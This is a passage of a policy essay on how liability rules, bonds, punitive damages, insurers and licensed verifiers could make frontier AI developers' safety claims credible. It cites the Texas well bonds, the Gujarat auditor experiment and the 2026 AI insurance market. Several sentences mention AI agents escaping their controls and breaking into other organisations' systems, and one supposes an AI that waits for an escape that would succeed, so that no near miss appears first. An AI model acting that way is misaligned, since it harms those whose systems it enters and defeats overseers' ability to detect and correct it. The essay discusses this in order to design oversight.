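| $16 trillion (coronavirus in the US) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

With the other figures unchanged, the richer developer would release a system that could do $1 trillion in harm only if it put the risk below about 1.4%, rather than 8%. That is still seven times the 0.2% that society would accept. Developers' growing wealth therefore makes their ordinary safety claims more credible, but it adds much less credibility to their catastrophic risk ratings.

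### Bailouts, and disasters that courts would not survive

A developer may also expect the government to reduce what it has to pay. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the president signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in grants, offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees and limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance cover. If the developer with $50 billion thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress would rescue it completely, its expected cost of losing in court falls to $30 billion, and the highest risk it will accept rises from 8% to about 13%.

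Trout thinks a bailout requires a disaster large enough to force the government to respond and an industry the government considers too important to lose. Frontier AI increasingly meets the second condition. Help could also take less obvious forms, such as cheap loans, government contracts or free emergency services. Treasury Secretary Bessent's opposition to liability exemptions is some evidence against a bailout, but it wouldn't bind whoever is in office after a catastrophe.

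Public anger could equally lead to harsher treatment. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon spill and found that BP received little such charity, although it relied on the government's emergency response. An airline whose planes were hijacked attracts more sympathy than a developer that ignored its own test results, so a developer that counted on a rescue would be taking a considerable risk.

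In the worst cases, nobody would be able to sue. Weil notes that the legal system might not function after some catastrophes. A pandemic that killed a large part of the population would leave many claims without claimants, and a developer has no financial reason to fear a judgment if no court will exist to issue it. Its executives would still have reason to fear for their own lives, but that reason does not depend on liability law.

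### What companies do when they can't be made to pay

Companies sometimes reorganise so that whoever does the dangerous work has few assets to lose. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied what happened as American courts became more willing to award damages for diseases that appear decades after exposure to a dangerous substance. They compared how much the number of small companies grew between 1967 and 1980 in industries that exposed workers to different levels of hazard.

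Small companies multiplied faster in more hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20%. A large manufacturer could hand a dangerous process to a small supplier, which would distribute its assets or shut down long before the workers fell ill.

Their evidence is indirect, since they saw the pattern across industries but not why each company made its decision. Small companies might have spread in hazardous industries partly for other reasons, such as avoiding trade unions. An AI disaster could also follow its cause within days, leaving less time for a company to disappear. But a developer could choose its structure in advance, for instance by licensing a model to a small company that runs risky agents for paying clients.

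Better evidence comes from Texas, where oil and gas producers have to plug their wells when they finish using them. Unplugged wells can leak oil and salt water into the groundwater, and if the producer has gone bankrupt, the state has to pay to plug them. Until 2001, most producers could operate by paying a small annual fee. The state then began to require a bond or similar guarantee from every producer, typically $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for more.

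Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) analysed the rule's effects by comparing each company's production and environmental violations before and after the rule applied to it. It also compared small producers with large ones, which had always had enough assets to be worth suing. An earlier version of the study found that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately. Most were small and had poor environmental records, and larger companies with better records took over most of their production.

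The small producers that stayed became more careful, leaving fewer wells unplugged and breaking fewer of the rules that protect groundwater. In the earlier version, the smallest 80% of producers also cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% produced as much as before. The theory predicts this if the small companies had been ignoring costs they never expected to pay.

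The Texas bonds were modest but still drove out many of the worst operators. However, surety companies had records of what it costs to plug a well and how often producers fail to do it. They would have no similar records for frontier AI, and a bond of a few hundred thousand dollars would make no difference to a company that spends billions on a model.

### Minimum assets

The simplest remedy is to forbid companies from doing something dangerous unless they have enough money to pay for the harm it could cause. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), this rule keeps out the companies that would take the least care. It doesn't make the remaining companies more careful, and it excludes some that ought to be allowed in. For example, a chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of damage but have an expected damage of only $100,000.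 Its owner may be able to pay $100,000 to operate it without having several million dollars.

For that reason, the best minimum asset requirement is lower than the full harm. Whether it works better than compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a company is and adjust its premium. If they can, insurance is better, because it rewards care and lets in companies that can afford the premium but not the full loss.

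Insurance can make a company less careful if insurers can't observe its precautions. In one of Shavell's examples, put here in millions of dollars, a company with $50 million could cause $100 million in harm. A precaution costing $2.49 million would cut the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. This reduces the company's expected loss by 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, which is slightly more than the precaution's cost, so the company takes it. Suppose the law then makes the company buy enough insurance to cover the rest of the harm, and the insurer charges about $8.8 million because it expects no precautions. The company has only $41.2 million left to lose, so the precaution would save it only $2.06 million, and it stops taking it.

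The best rule depends on how care reduces harm. In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied care that makes an accident less severe and found that it could be best to ban judgment-proof parties. Both kinds of care matter for AI. Better training might make an agent less likely to attack other computers, while a rapid shutdown would limit the damage if it did.

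A minimum for AI developers would have to apply to money that claimants could reach, such as government bonds in a separate account. A requirement based on market value would fail just when claimants needed the money. Holding $20 billion this way would cost a developer $800 million a year if it could have earned four percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere. The largest companies could afford that, but most of their potential competitors couldn't. Trout adds that raising the minimum pushes struggling companies closer to shutting down, which could make them less careful.

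### Surety bonds

A company that can't cover damages can ask a surety to guarantee payment. A surety bond looks like insurance, but it protects the public rather than the company that buys it. An insurer expects some claims and pays them out of everyone's premiums, whereas a surety pays if the company fails in a specified duty, then demands the money back from the company. Like a bank making a loan, a surety often asks for collateral.

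A bond weakens a company's incentive to be careful much less than insurance does, because the company must repay the surety for any claim it pays. The surety loses money only if the company fails in its duty and can't repay, so it has reason to investigate both risks. An insurer can often refuse to pay if the policyholder lied to it, but a surety generally has to pay an innocent beneficiary even if the company deceived it about the risk.

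A regulator could require a developer to post a bond before giving its agents more freedom, with payment due if, for example, an agent broke into someone else's computers. The bond would put a visible sum behind the developer's claim that its controls work. But if the developer deposited $5 billion as collateral for a $5 billion bond, the surety would risk nothing and have no reason to examine the controls. Outsiders would learn from the surety's agreement only that the developer had $5 billion. They would learn more if the surety accepted little collateral, but a surety with no way to judge the risk would refuse to do so.

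Rich developers would probably ask to guarantee themselves, as American coal companies did. A 1977 federal law requires mining companies to provide a bond before they start and to restore the land when they finish. It lets states accept a financially strong company's own promise, known as a self-bond, without collateral or an outside surety.

In 2015 and 2016 three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt as demand for coal fell. Together they had about $2 billion in self-bonds, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Peabody had passed the financial strength test using a subsidiary's accounts, which left out much of the group's debt. Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds and settled for a priority claim to $61 million during Alpha's bankruptcy.

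The companies later replaced most of these promises with outside guarantees as they emerged from bankruptcy, so taxpayers avoided the largest losses. The Accountability Office still recommended in 2018 that Congress consider ending self-bonding. A company's own promise is worth least when the company fails, which is the event the bond is supposed to cover. An AI developer's self-bond would have the same defect, because the disaster that made the bond payable could also bankrupt the developer.

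### Punitive damages for near misses

No bond or insurance minimum could cover a trillion-dollar loss. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk in advance, when a court finds them liable for a smaller accident they can pay for. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the catastrophe the same conduct might have caused.

Suppose a developer runs a powerful agent with weak controls. This has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which the developer could never pay, and a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident, with damages it could pay. The expected catastrophic harm is $1 trillion divided by 1,000, or $1 billion. To make the developer expect to pay that much, courts would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after each smaller accident, because the chance of one is only 1 in 10. These damages would be in addition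 to compensation for the accident's victims.

If only half of the smaller accidents led to a judgment, the award would have to be $20 billion. If instead the smaller accident had only a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the award would have to be $100 billion, which might be more than the developer could pay. The method therefore works only when smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. This developer has $50 billion to lose, so the smaller accident would have to be at least 20 times as likely as the catastrophe for the method to work.

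The penalty also has to apply to accidents with the same causes as the catastrophe. Otherwise a developer could reduce its bill by preventing only the small accidents. Weil thinks the causes overlap, because tighter containment and closer monitoring of agents help prevent both small accidents and catastrophes. The Hugging Face break-in supports his view, since many of the worst scenarios also require an agent to escape its controls. The overlap is less clear when a criminal uses a model to design a biological weapon.

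Someone would also have to prove how likely a catastrophe was. If the chance was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the correct award would be $1 billion rather than $10 billion, and a jury could hardly tell which figure was right. The developer's own estimate might be the best evidence available, which would give its lawyers another reason to discourage anyone from making one.

The US Constitution's limits on punitive damages are a further difficulty. In 2003 the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award against the insurer State Farm, where the compensation was $1 million. The Court said that few awards well above nine times the compensation would be lawful. If Hugging Face lost $3.2 million, as assumed earlier, nine times that would be about $29 million. A $10 billion award would be more than 3,000 times its loss.

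An earlier case is more encouraging for Weil. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages although the victim had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. A $10 billion award is likewise small compared with a possible $1 trillion loss. But most of that loss would have fallen on people outside the lawsuit, and in 2007 the Court ruled that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming such people. Most states also allow punitive damages only for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, such as malice or recklessness. Congress could avoid some of these problems by creating a fine payable to the government, although the Constitution forbids excessive fines as well.

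Near misses may not happen, or may never come to court. An AI system that could recognise when an escape would fail might wait until one would succeed, so there would be no near miss beforehand. When there is a near miss, the victim may not know about it, like two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, or may prefer not to sue, like Hugging Face.

Large awards would also give developers more reason to hide accidents. Suppose a developer discovers a near miss that would cost it $10 billion, and thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone else will find out. To make disclosure cheaper than concealment on average, the law would need to add a penalty of more than $40 billion for concealment that is discovered. The total of more than $50 billion would exceed everything the developer in the example has.

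## Insurers as a check on a developer's safety claims

A court examines a developer's safety claims only after an accident, if at all. An insurer has to judge the risk beforehand to set a price, and it loses money if that price is too low. Outsiders could therefore learn something from an insurer's decision to cover an AI system that they can't learn from the developer's own certificate. How much they learn depends on what the insurer checked and how much it stands to lose.

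### From application to claim

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays its customers' invoices. The company wants $10 million of insurance in case the agent pays the wrong people and the customers sue.

The insurer first uses an application form to ask which model the agent runs on, which accounts it can reach, which payments a person must approve, and what has gone wrong so far. According to National Law Review, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy (treat it as if it had never existed) if an answer proves false.

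Truthful answers aren't enough if the company doesn't know how often its agent fails. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers also test the system through performance evaluations, in which the agent does realistic tasks, and red teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. For some systems, they also recommend chaos testing, in which testers break parts of the agent's environment to see how it responds.

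Tests reveal little about rare failures. If the agent makes 3,000 test payments without a serious error, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. An agent that makes a million payments a year could still make hundreds of serious errors. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the insurer would need about 300,000 test payments without a serious error, and the test payments would have to resemble real ones. The company's records of real payments can provide some of the missing evidence.

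Next, the insurer sets a price. Suppose it estimates from the tests and records that 1 payment in 100,000 leads to a claim, and that the average claim costs $30,000. With a million payments a year, it expects ten claims costing $300,000 in total. It adds $60,000 in case one fault causes many errors at once. If costs and profit take 40% of the premium, the premium is $360,000 divided by 0.6, or $600,000. If having a person approve large payments would halve the expected claims to $150,000 and leave the extra $60,000 unchanged, the premium would fall to $350,000. The company would gain from adding the approvals if they cost less than the $250,000 saved.

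Trout and colleagues favour this kind of pricing because AI changes too quickly for insurers to rely on past insurance claims. They note that the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months.

The policy also lists what the insurer won't pay for. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Hunton, so the company might lose its cover by switching to a newer model. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, which could describe almost any large language model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, because one such failure could affect thousands of policyholders. The insurer could enforce that exclusion only if it could tell from the agent's logs where the fault lay. The insurer might make good logs a condition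 of cover, along with the human approvals that earned the discount.

During the policy term, the insurer has to check that the company keeps to these conditions. It can repeat its tests. Trout and colleagues also hope that model developers will eventually supply data on how policyholders use their models, which would make monitoring much cheaper. But when the policyholder is a frontier developer, the insurer would be relying on data from the company whose claims it is checking.

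An insurer should reassess the risk after a large change. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover all of a developer's operations, with a new assessment after a frontier training run, after the public release of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), or when a model shows abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about three months, so its insurer might have to start one assessment before finishing the last.

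Finally, when someone makes a claim, the insurer decides whether the policy covers it. National Law Review gives the example of an AI tool that adds a false note to a patient's record. If a doctor misses the error and makes a fatal misdiagnosis, the doctor's malpractice insurer should pay. If the note automatically triggers a prescription instead, the insurer could argue that no professional made a mistake. Similarly, a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue AI agent does, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS.

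An insurer can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing with the policyholder on a measurable trigger for payment. Under a policy that the reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018, they set a target for a model's accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the model falls short. This works for a tool that screens mortgage applications, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model would help a terrorist.

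### Whose judgment becomes credible

Insurance reduces what a developer stands to lose from an accident. Suppose an accident with the invoice agent would cost the developer $10 million, and its policy has a $500,000 deductible. The developer would bear only a twentieth of the loss, so its assurance that the agent is safe deserves less trust than it would without insurance. The insurer would bear the other $9.5 million, so an outsider who trusts the agent because the developer is insured is trusting the insurer's judgment.

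That judgment is worth little if the insurer didn't investigate. An insurer that read the developer's system card and accepted its conclusions would have put up money without adding any information. Most insurers have done even less. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning it comes from ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. An insurer that hasn't noticed it is covering an AI agent can't have judged the agent safe.

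An insurer also cares about what it will have to pay, not about safety as such. It could charge a low premium to cover a model that helps criminals if it expected courts to hold the criminals liable rather than the developer, or if victims could never find out which model the criminals had used. These obstacles to holding the developer liable weaken both the developer's incentive to be careful and the insurer's incentive to check the developer's safety claims.

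### What a premium reveals

Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year for insurance with a $50 million limit, and 40% of the premium goes to the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer then expects to pay out $600,000 a year in claims. If every claim were for the full $50 million, the chance of a claim would be $600,000 divided by $50 million, or 1.2% a year. The insurer probably expects some smaller claims too, so 1.2% is the highest chance of a full $50 million claim consistent with the premium. If it expected to pay $400,000 a year in smaller claims, that chance would be 0.4%.

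This assumes the insurer intends to make money, but a new insurer might accept a loss to win customers. If it were willing to lose $400,000 a year, its expected payout could be $1 million, and the ceiling would rise to 2%. It might also pass 90% of the risk to reinsurers and keep only $5 million at risk. The reinsurers would have the other $45 million at risk, but might rely on the first insurer's assessment instead of making their own.

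The 1.2% is also the chance that the insurer pays, which can be much lower than the chance of harm. If the victims of a $50 million accident had only a one-in-ten chance of winning in court, the same premium would be consistent with a 12% chance that the developer causes such an accident.

The insurer would pay the same for a $51 million accident as for a $1 trillion disaster, so the policy doesn't show how far a loss might exceed $50 million. The 1.2% ceiling also applies to disasters, provided that the policy covers them and the insurer would still be able to pay. But in the earlier example, the highest risk society would accept from a release that could do $1 trillion in harm was 0.2%. An insurer could think the risk was six times that high and still find the policy profitable.

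A premium of this size also gives a large developer little reason to change its behaviour. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in 2026, so it would hardly notice if its insurer doubled a $1 million premium. For a small company that sells a single agent, the same increase could make the product unprofitable.

### What outsiders get to see

Outsiders need to know both the premium and the limit to do this calculation. If the developer had paid $10 million for the same cover, the ceiling would be 12%, but the announcement that it was insured would be the same.

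The developer, the insurer, the broker and any reinsurers know the price of a policy, but outsiders may not. In the United States, insurers that sell standard policies must file their forms and rates with state regulators, but specialist insurers of unusual risks are largely exempt, and many of the new AI policies come from them. Researchers also struggle to find out what the policies cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied mostly on marketing material, regulatory filings and press reports, because insurers rarely publish their contracts. They acknowledge that they would have counted substantially fewer threats as covered if they had required evidence from the policy wording.

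Test results are usually confidential too. A developer can announce that it passed without publishing its score or the tests its agent did worst on. It might have a legitimate reason, since a detailed list of an agent's weaknesses would help attackers. But outsiders then know only that an insurer saw some evidence and agreed to a price.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored using a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. If a developer's captive covers its model, the developer is still covering losses with its own money, and nobody independent has judged the risk. Trout wants the law to require cover for specific catastrophic risks, and would not let developers meet that requirement with a captive of this kind.

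Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialist policies to the biggest AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors. A policy shows that an outside party has assessed the risk, even if it covers far less than the possible loss. Insurers often base these policies on simulations of how likely the model is to make errors, which the newspaper calls a "de facto audit". But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars doesn't need a $50 million payout. If it buys the policy mainly to reassure others, the question is whether an insurer would assess its safety more honestly than an ordinary auditor would.

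### Weil's case against auditors that developers choose

An independent verification organization (IVO) would issue certificates without providing insurance. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The government would set safety outcomes and license private bodies to check whether developers achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned that version into a model law.

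Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than officials do and can update their standards faster than a legislature can. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal officials. Some states have gone further and considered giving legal benefits to developers that get an IVO's approval.

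Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own IVO. An IVO that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and the developer can shop around for a lenient one. He compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling and could switch to another agency, and the agencies gave high ratings to investments that later collapsed.

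An insurer would behave differently from an IVO. Suppose a developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a $50 million accident each year. An IVO that charges $1 million a year would lose that fee by refusing to approve the system. Approving it would lose the IVO money on average only if an accident would cost the IVO more than $20 million, which many testing firms don't have. An insurer with a $50 million limit would expect to pay $2.5 million a year in claims, so it would turn the developer down or charge about $4.2 million, enough to cover those claims and leave 40% of the premium for costs and profit.

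Weil supports his case with two organisations that test products, one of which is Underwriters Laboratories. Fire insurers backed its founding because they paid when buildings burned, and it began testing electrical equipment in 1894. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so manufacturers need a certificate that buyers trust. But frontier AI often endangers people who never bought it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

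His other example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. Its ratings include how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians don't buy the cars, but insurers pay when a driver injures a pedestrian, so insurers want the ratings to be accurate.

This second example fits AI developers less well than it seems to. The institute works for many insurers at once and publishes its results, and carmakers neither choose it nor pay it. An AI developer would choose its own insurer and probably pick the cheapest. If several insurers competed, the lowest quote would tend to come from the one that had underestimated the risk most.

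Weil answers that an insurer that underprices the risk pays for its mistake in claims, but the insurer may take a long time to find out. If the chance of a full loss is 5% a year, an insurer has a 60% chance of going ten years without one. Its underwriters could collect a decade of bonuses for a policy that loses money on average. The penalty is much more reliable for small, frequent losses, because the insurer would quickly learn from claims that its price was wrong.

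Weil accepts that the incentive fails for extreme disasters. An insurer that couldn't pay for one would have no more at stake than an auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Disclosure would also let outsiders compare the insurer's assessment of ordinary risks with the developer's published rating.

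### Licences and reputation

Supporters of IVOs know about the conflict of interest and would have the government revoke the licence of any IVO that was too lenient. In a paper that Fathom paid for, CSIS argues that this makes IVOs different from the rating agencies, which it describes as "supervised by no one". Bills in Connecticut and Ohio also forbid an IVO's staff to own shares in the companies they verify or to work for them.

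The risk of losing its licence can deter an IVO from approving a dangerous system, just as the risk of losing capital deters an insurer. Suppose an IVO expects its licence to earn it $100 million in future profits, and there is a 50% chance that the government would revoke the licence after an accident. If the dangerous system has a 5% yearly chance of an accident, approving it costs the IVO an expected 5% × 50% × $100 million, or $2.5 million a year. This equals the insurer's expected payout and exceeds the $1 million fee.

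But an IVO must value its licence and believe that the government would revoke it. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so an IVO that loses one as a client might lose a large part of its income. If the government licensed only a few IVOs, revoking one licence could leave several developers without a verifier. Accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving only four large international firms. In 2005 American prosecutors decided not to indict one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, and many observers attributed the decision partly to fear of losing another firm.

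Andersen also shows the limits of reputation. It was one of the world's most respected accounting firms, yet it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000 for auditing and consulting. Andersen's partners together had far more than that to lose from a scandal, but those who dealt with Enron had their own careers and bonuses to consider.

The rating agencies did have some government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised certain agencies since 1975, and a 2006 law gave it the power to register and inspect them. But the law barred it from regulating how they reached their ratings, and by the time it took effect they had already rated many of the worst investments. A licence is therefore unlikely to keep an IVO honest unless officials can question its conclusions.

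Weil doubts that government officials could second-guess the IVOs, because a government with enough expertise to do so would have much less need for them. This overlooks the option of checking only a sample of their work. A small team of officials might be unable to test every frontier model but could repeat a few of an IVO's tests each year. The draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the government's AI standards centre $100 million a year and let its director order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

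CSIS adds that an insurer could use an IVO's report to set its price and would still have its own money at stake. Weil partly accepts this point and expects insurers to hire outside testers. Insurers would then choose and pay the testers, which removes the conflict of interest without requiring insurers to become experts in AI.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. Gujarat required certain polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

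The other factories hired auditors as usual. In the changed system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so hiring better people doesn't fully explain the difference. Factories audited under the new system also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

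These results strongly support Weil's objection to auditors that developers choose and pay. They give less support to his remedy, because random assignment, central payment and repeat checks made the Gujarat auditors more honest without putting any insurer's capital at risk. A government could set up IVOs in the same way, by charging developers a fee and assigning the verifiers itself. The experiment changed all of these rules together, so it can't show whether any one of them would have been enough.

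An AI verifier's work would also be harder to check. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the two numbers. Officials could rerun a test of how often an agent leaves its sandbox, but they couldn't measure whether the risk of a catastrophe was "low". Independent assignment would make verifiers more willing to report bad results, but it wouldn't help them estimate risks that nobody knows how to measure.

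### The market in 2026

So far, insurers offer frontier developers much less cover than Weil's proposal would need. The table lists some specialist products on sale in 2026, with limits reported by Hindustan Times and CSIS.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by an AI model | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Harm caused by AI agents | $50 million |
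| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Not reported |

AIUC comes closest to being both an insurer and a verifier. It covers companies whose agents pass an audit against its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and undergo outside tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. According to Fortune (2025), one AIUC founder was an early Anthropic employee and another had been METR's chief operating officer. The company therefore probably understands frontier models better than most insurers do.

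However, the firm that judges the risk isn't always the one that pays if that judgment is wrong. Testudo sells policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and Armilla has a similar arrangement. Firms like these typically earn a commission on each policy, while the insurers pay most of the claims. Unless the commission depends on the claims, the firm has some of the same reasons as a paid auditor to be lenient.

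OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025. That is a large policy for this market, but it is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case. Testudo's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

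Meanwhile, ordinary insurers have been preparing to stop covering AI. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025, for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three forms:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
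- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

The words "arising out of" can make an exclusion very broad. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a building contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an even broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover merely because the complaint mentions AI. National Law Review points out that very broad wording can backfire on insurers, because courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against them.

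By the end of July 2026, Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, had counted 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of them were in force, but Hunton gives 2,369 as the number filed. Fewer insurers are involved than these figures suggest, since one insurer that files in 40 states creates at least 40 records. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups are involved and that state regulators approved over 80% of requests for such exclusions.

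A filing lets insurers use an exclusion, but many may not have done so yet. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were using them. He defended exclusions by saying that insurers that can't exclude an unwanted risk might refuse to cover the customer at all.

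Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, protested against the exclusions in a letter to leading insurers in the autumn of 2026. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, called them a "backward step" that would cause more disputes. Marsh will advise its clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposes the exclusions. Studer conceded that AI agents create some "genuinely novel exposures".

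Almost everyone who describes this market has a commercial interest in it. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance for the businesses that the exclusions would affect. Trades Coverage sells policies to contractors. AIUC led the report by Trout and colleagues, which calls for more specialist AI insurance, and critics quoted in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* have pointed out AIUC's commercial interest. CSIS recommends the licensed verifiers that its sponsor promotes. These interests don't make their facts wrong, and insurers' own filings confirm that the exclusions exist, but forecasts of how large the uninsured losses will be, or how many customers want cover, deserve more caution.

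### What a refusal to insure means

The evidence suggests that most insurers haven't assessed the AI systems they decline to cover, so a refusal is weak evidence that experts have found a system dangerous. The standard exclusions apply to all generative AI, including carefully tested agents as well as reckless ones. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks."

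The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025. It reported that most answers reflected opinions rather than data, and that underwriters collected little information about how their customers used AI. Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. The last two surveys covered different people and different questions, but underwriters who knew their customers well would probably have been less confident.

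Frontier models are especially hard for insurers to assess. Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't properly evaluate the most capable models, because developers restricted access to them and the models had become too capable for the public tests. Insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk", in a phrase CSIS quotes. A developer that called its model safe but restricted insurers' access to it would be partly responsible for the high price of its insurance.

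Past losses don't help insurers much either, because the cases are too few and too different in size to give a sensible average. CSIS lists AI claims and losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

Insurers have one well-informed reason to hold back. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. An insurer can reasonably refuse to cover a thousand businesses that use the same model even if it thinks the model is quite safe, so such a refusal is weak evidence of how likely the model is to fail.

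In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026) expect the shortage to pass. They predict that specialist AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from a few small policies into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about ordinary accidents, for which claims will accumulate quickly. But their prediction is about whether businesses will be able to buy cover, and insurers could sell a great deal of it without learning to tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

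Insurers that know little about a developer's risk can still reward openness if they are willing to sell coverage. Suppose two developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million loss. One lets the insurer test its system thoroughly, so the insurer charges for a 1% risk, about $830,000 a year including costs and profit. The other refuses, so the insurer assumes a 5% risk and charges about $4.2 million. Weil calls this surcharge a tax on opacity. An outsider who saw the second premium couldn't tell whether the system was dangerous or the developer was secretive, but either would be a reason to trust the developer's certificate less.

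A blanket exclusion removes a developer's incentive to open its system to inspection, because doing so can't earn it cover. Outsiders would learn much more than they do from a blanket exclusion if an insurer that covered several developers' agents tested another one and turned it down. But they would seldom hear about the refusal, since the insurer would have seen the evidence in confidence and the rejected developer would have no reason to announce the result.

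## What insurers have done for safety in other industries

American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the 1860s. If insurance has usually made dangerous industries safer, outsiders have some reason to trust an insured AI developer even when they can't see its test results. But the record is mixed, and scholars of insurance law disagree about how to interpret it.

### Regulation or damage control

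Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for relying on insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Anyone who regulates behaviour has to know what people are doing, what they should be doing, and how large a reward or penalty would change what they do. The Cato Institute's condensed version, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, argues that government officials usually have no advantage in getting this information and are not paid for results. Insurers have records of past claims, and they lose money when they misjudge a risk. A review on the legal website Jotwell describes competition as key to insurers' motive for reducing risks.

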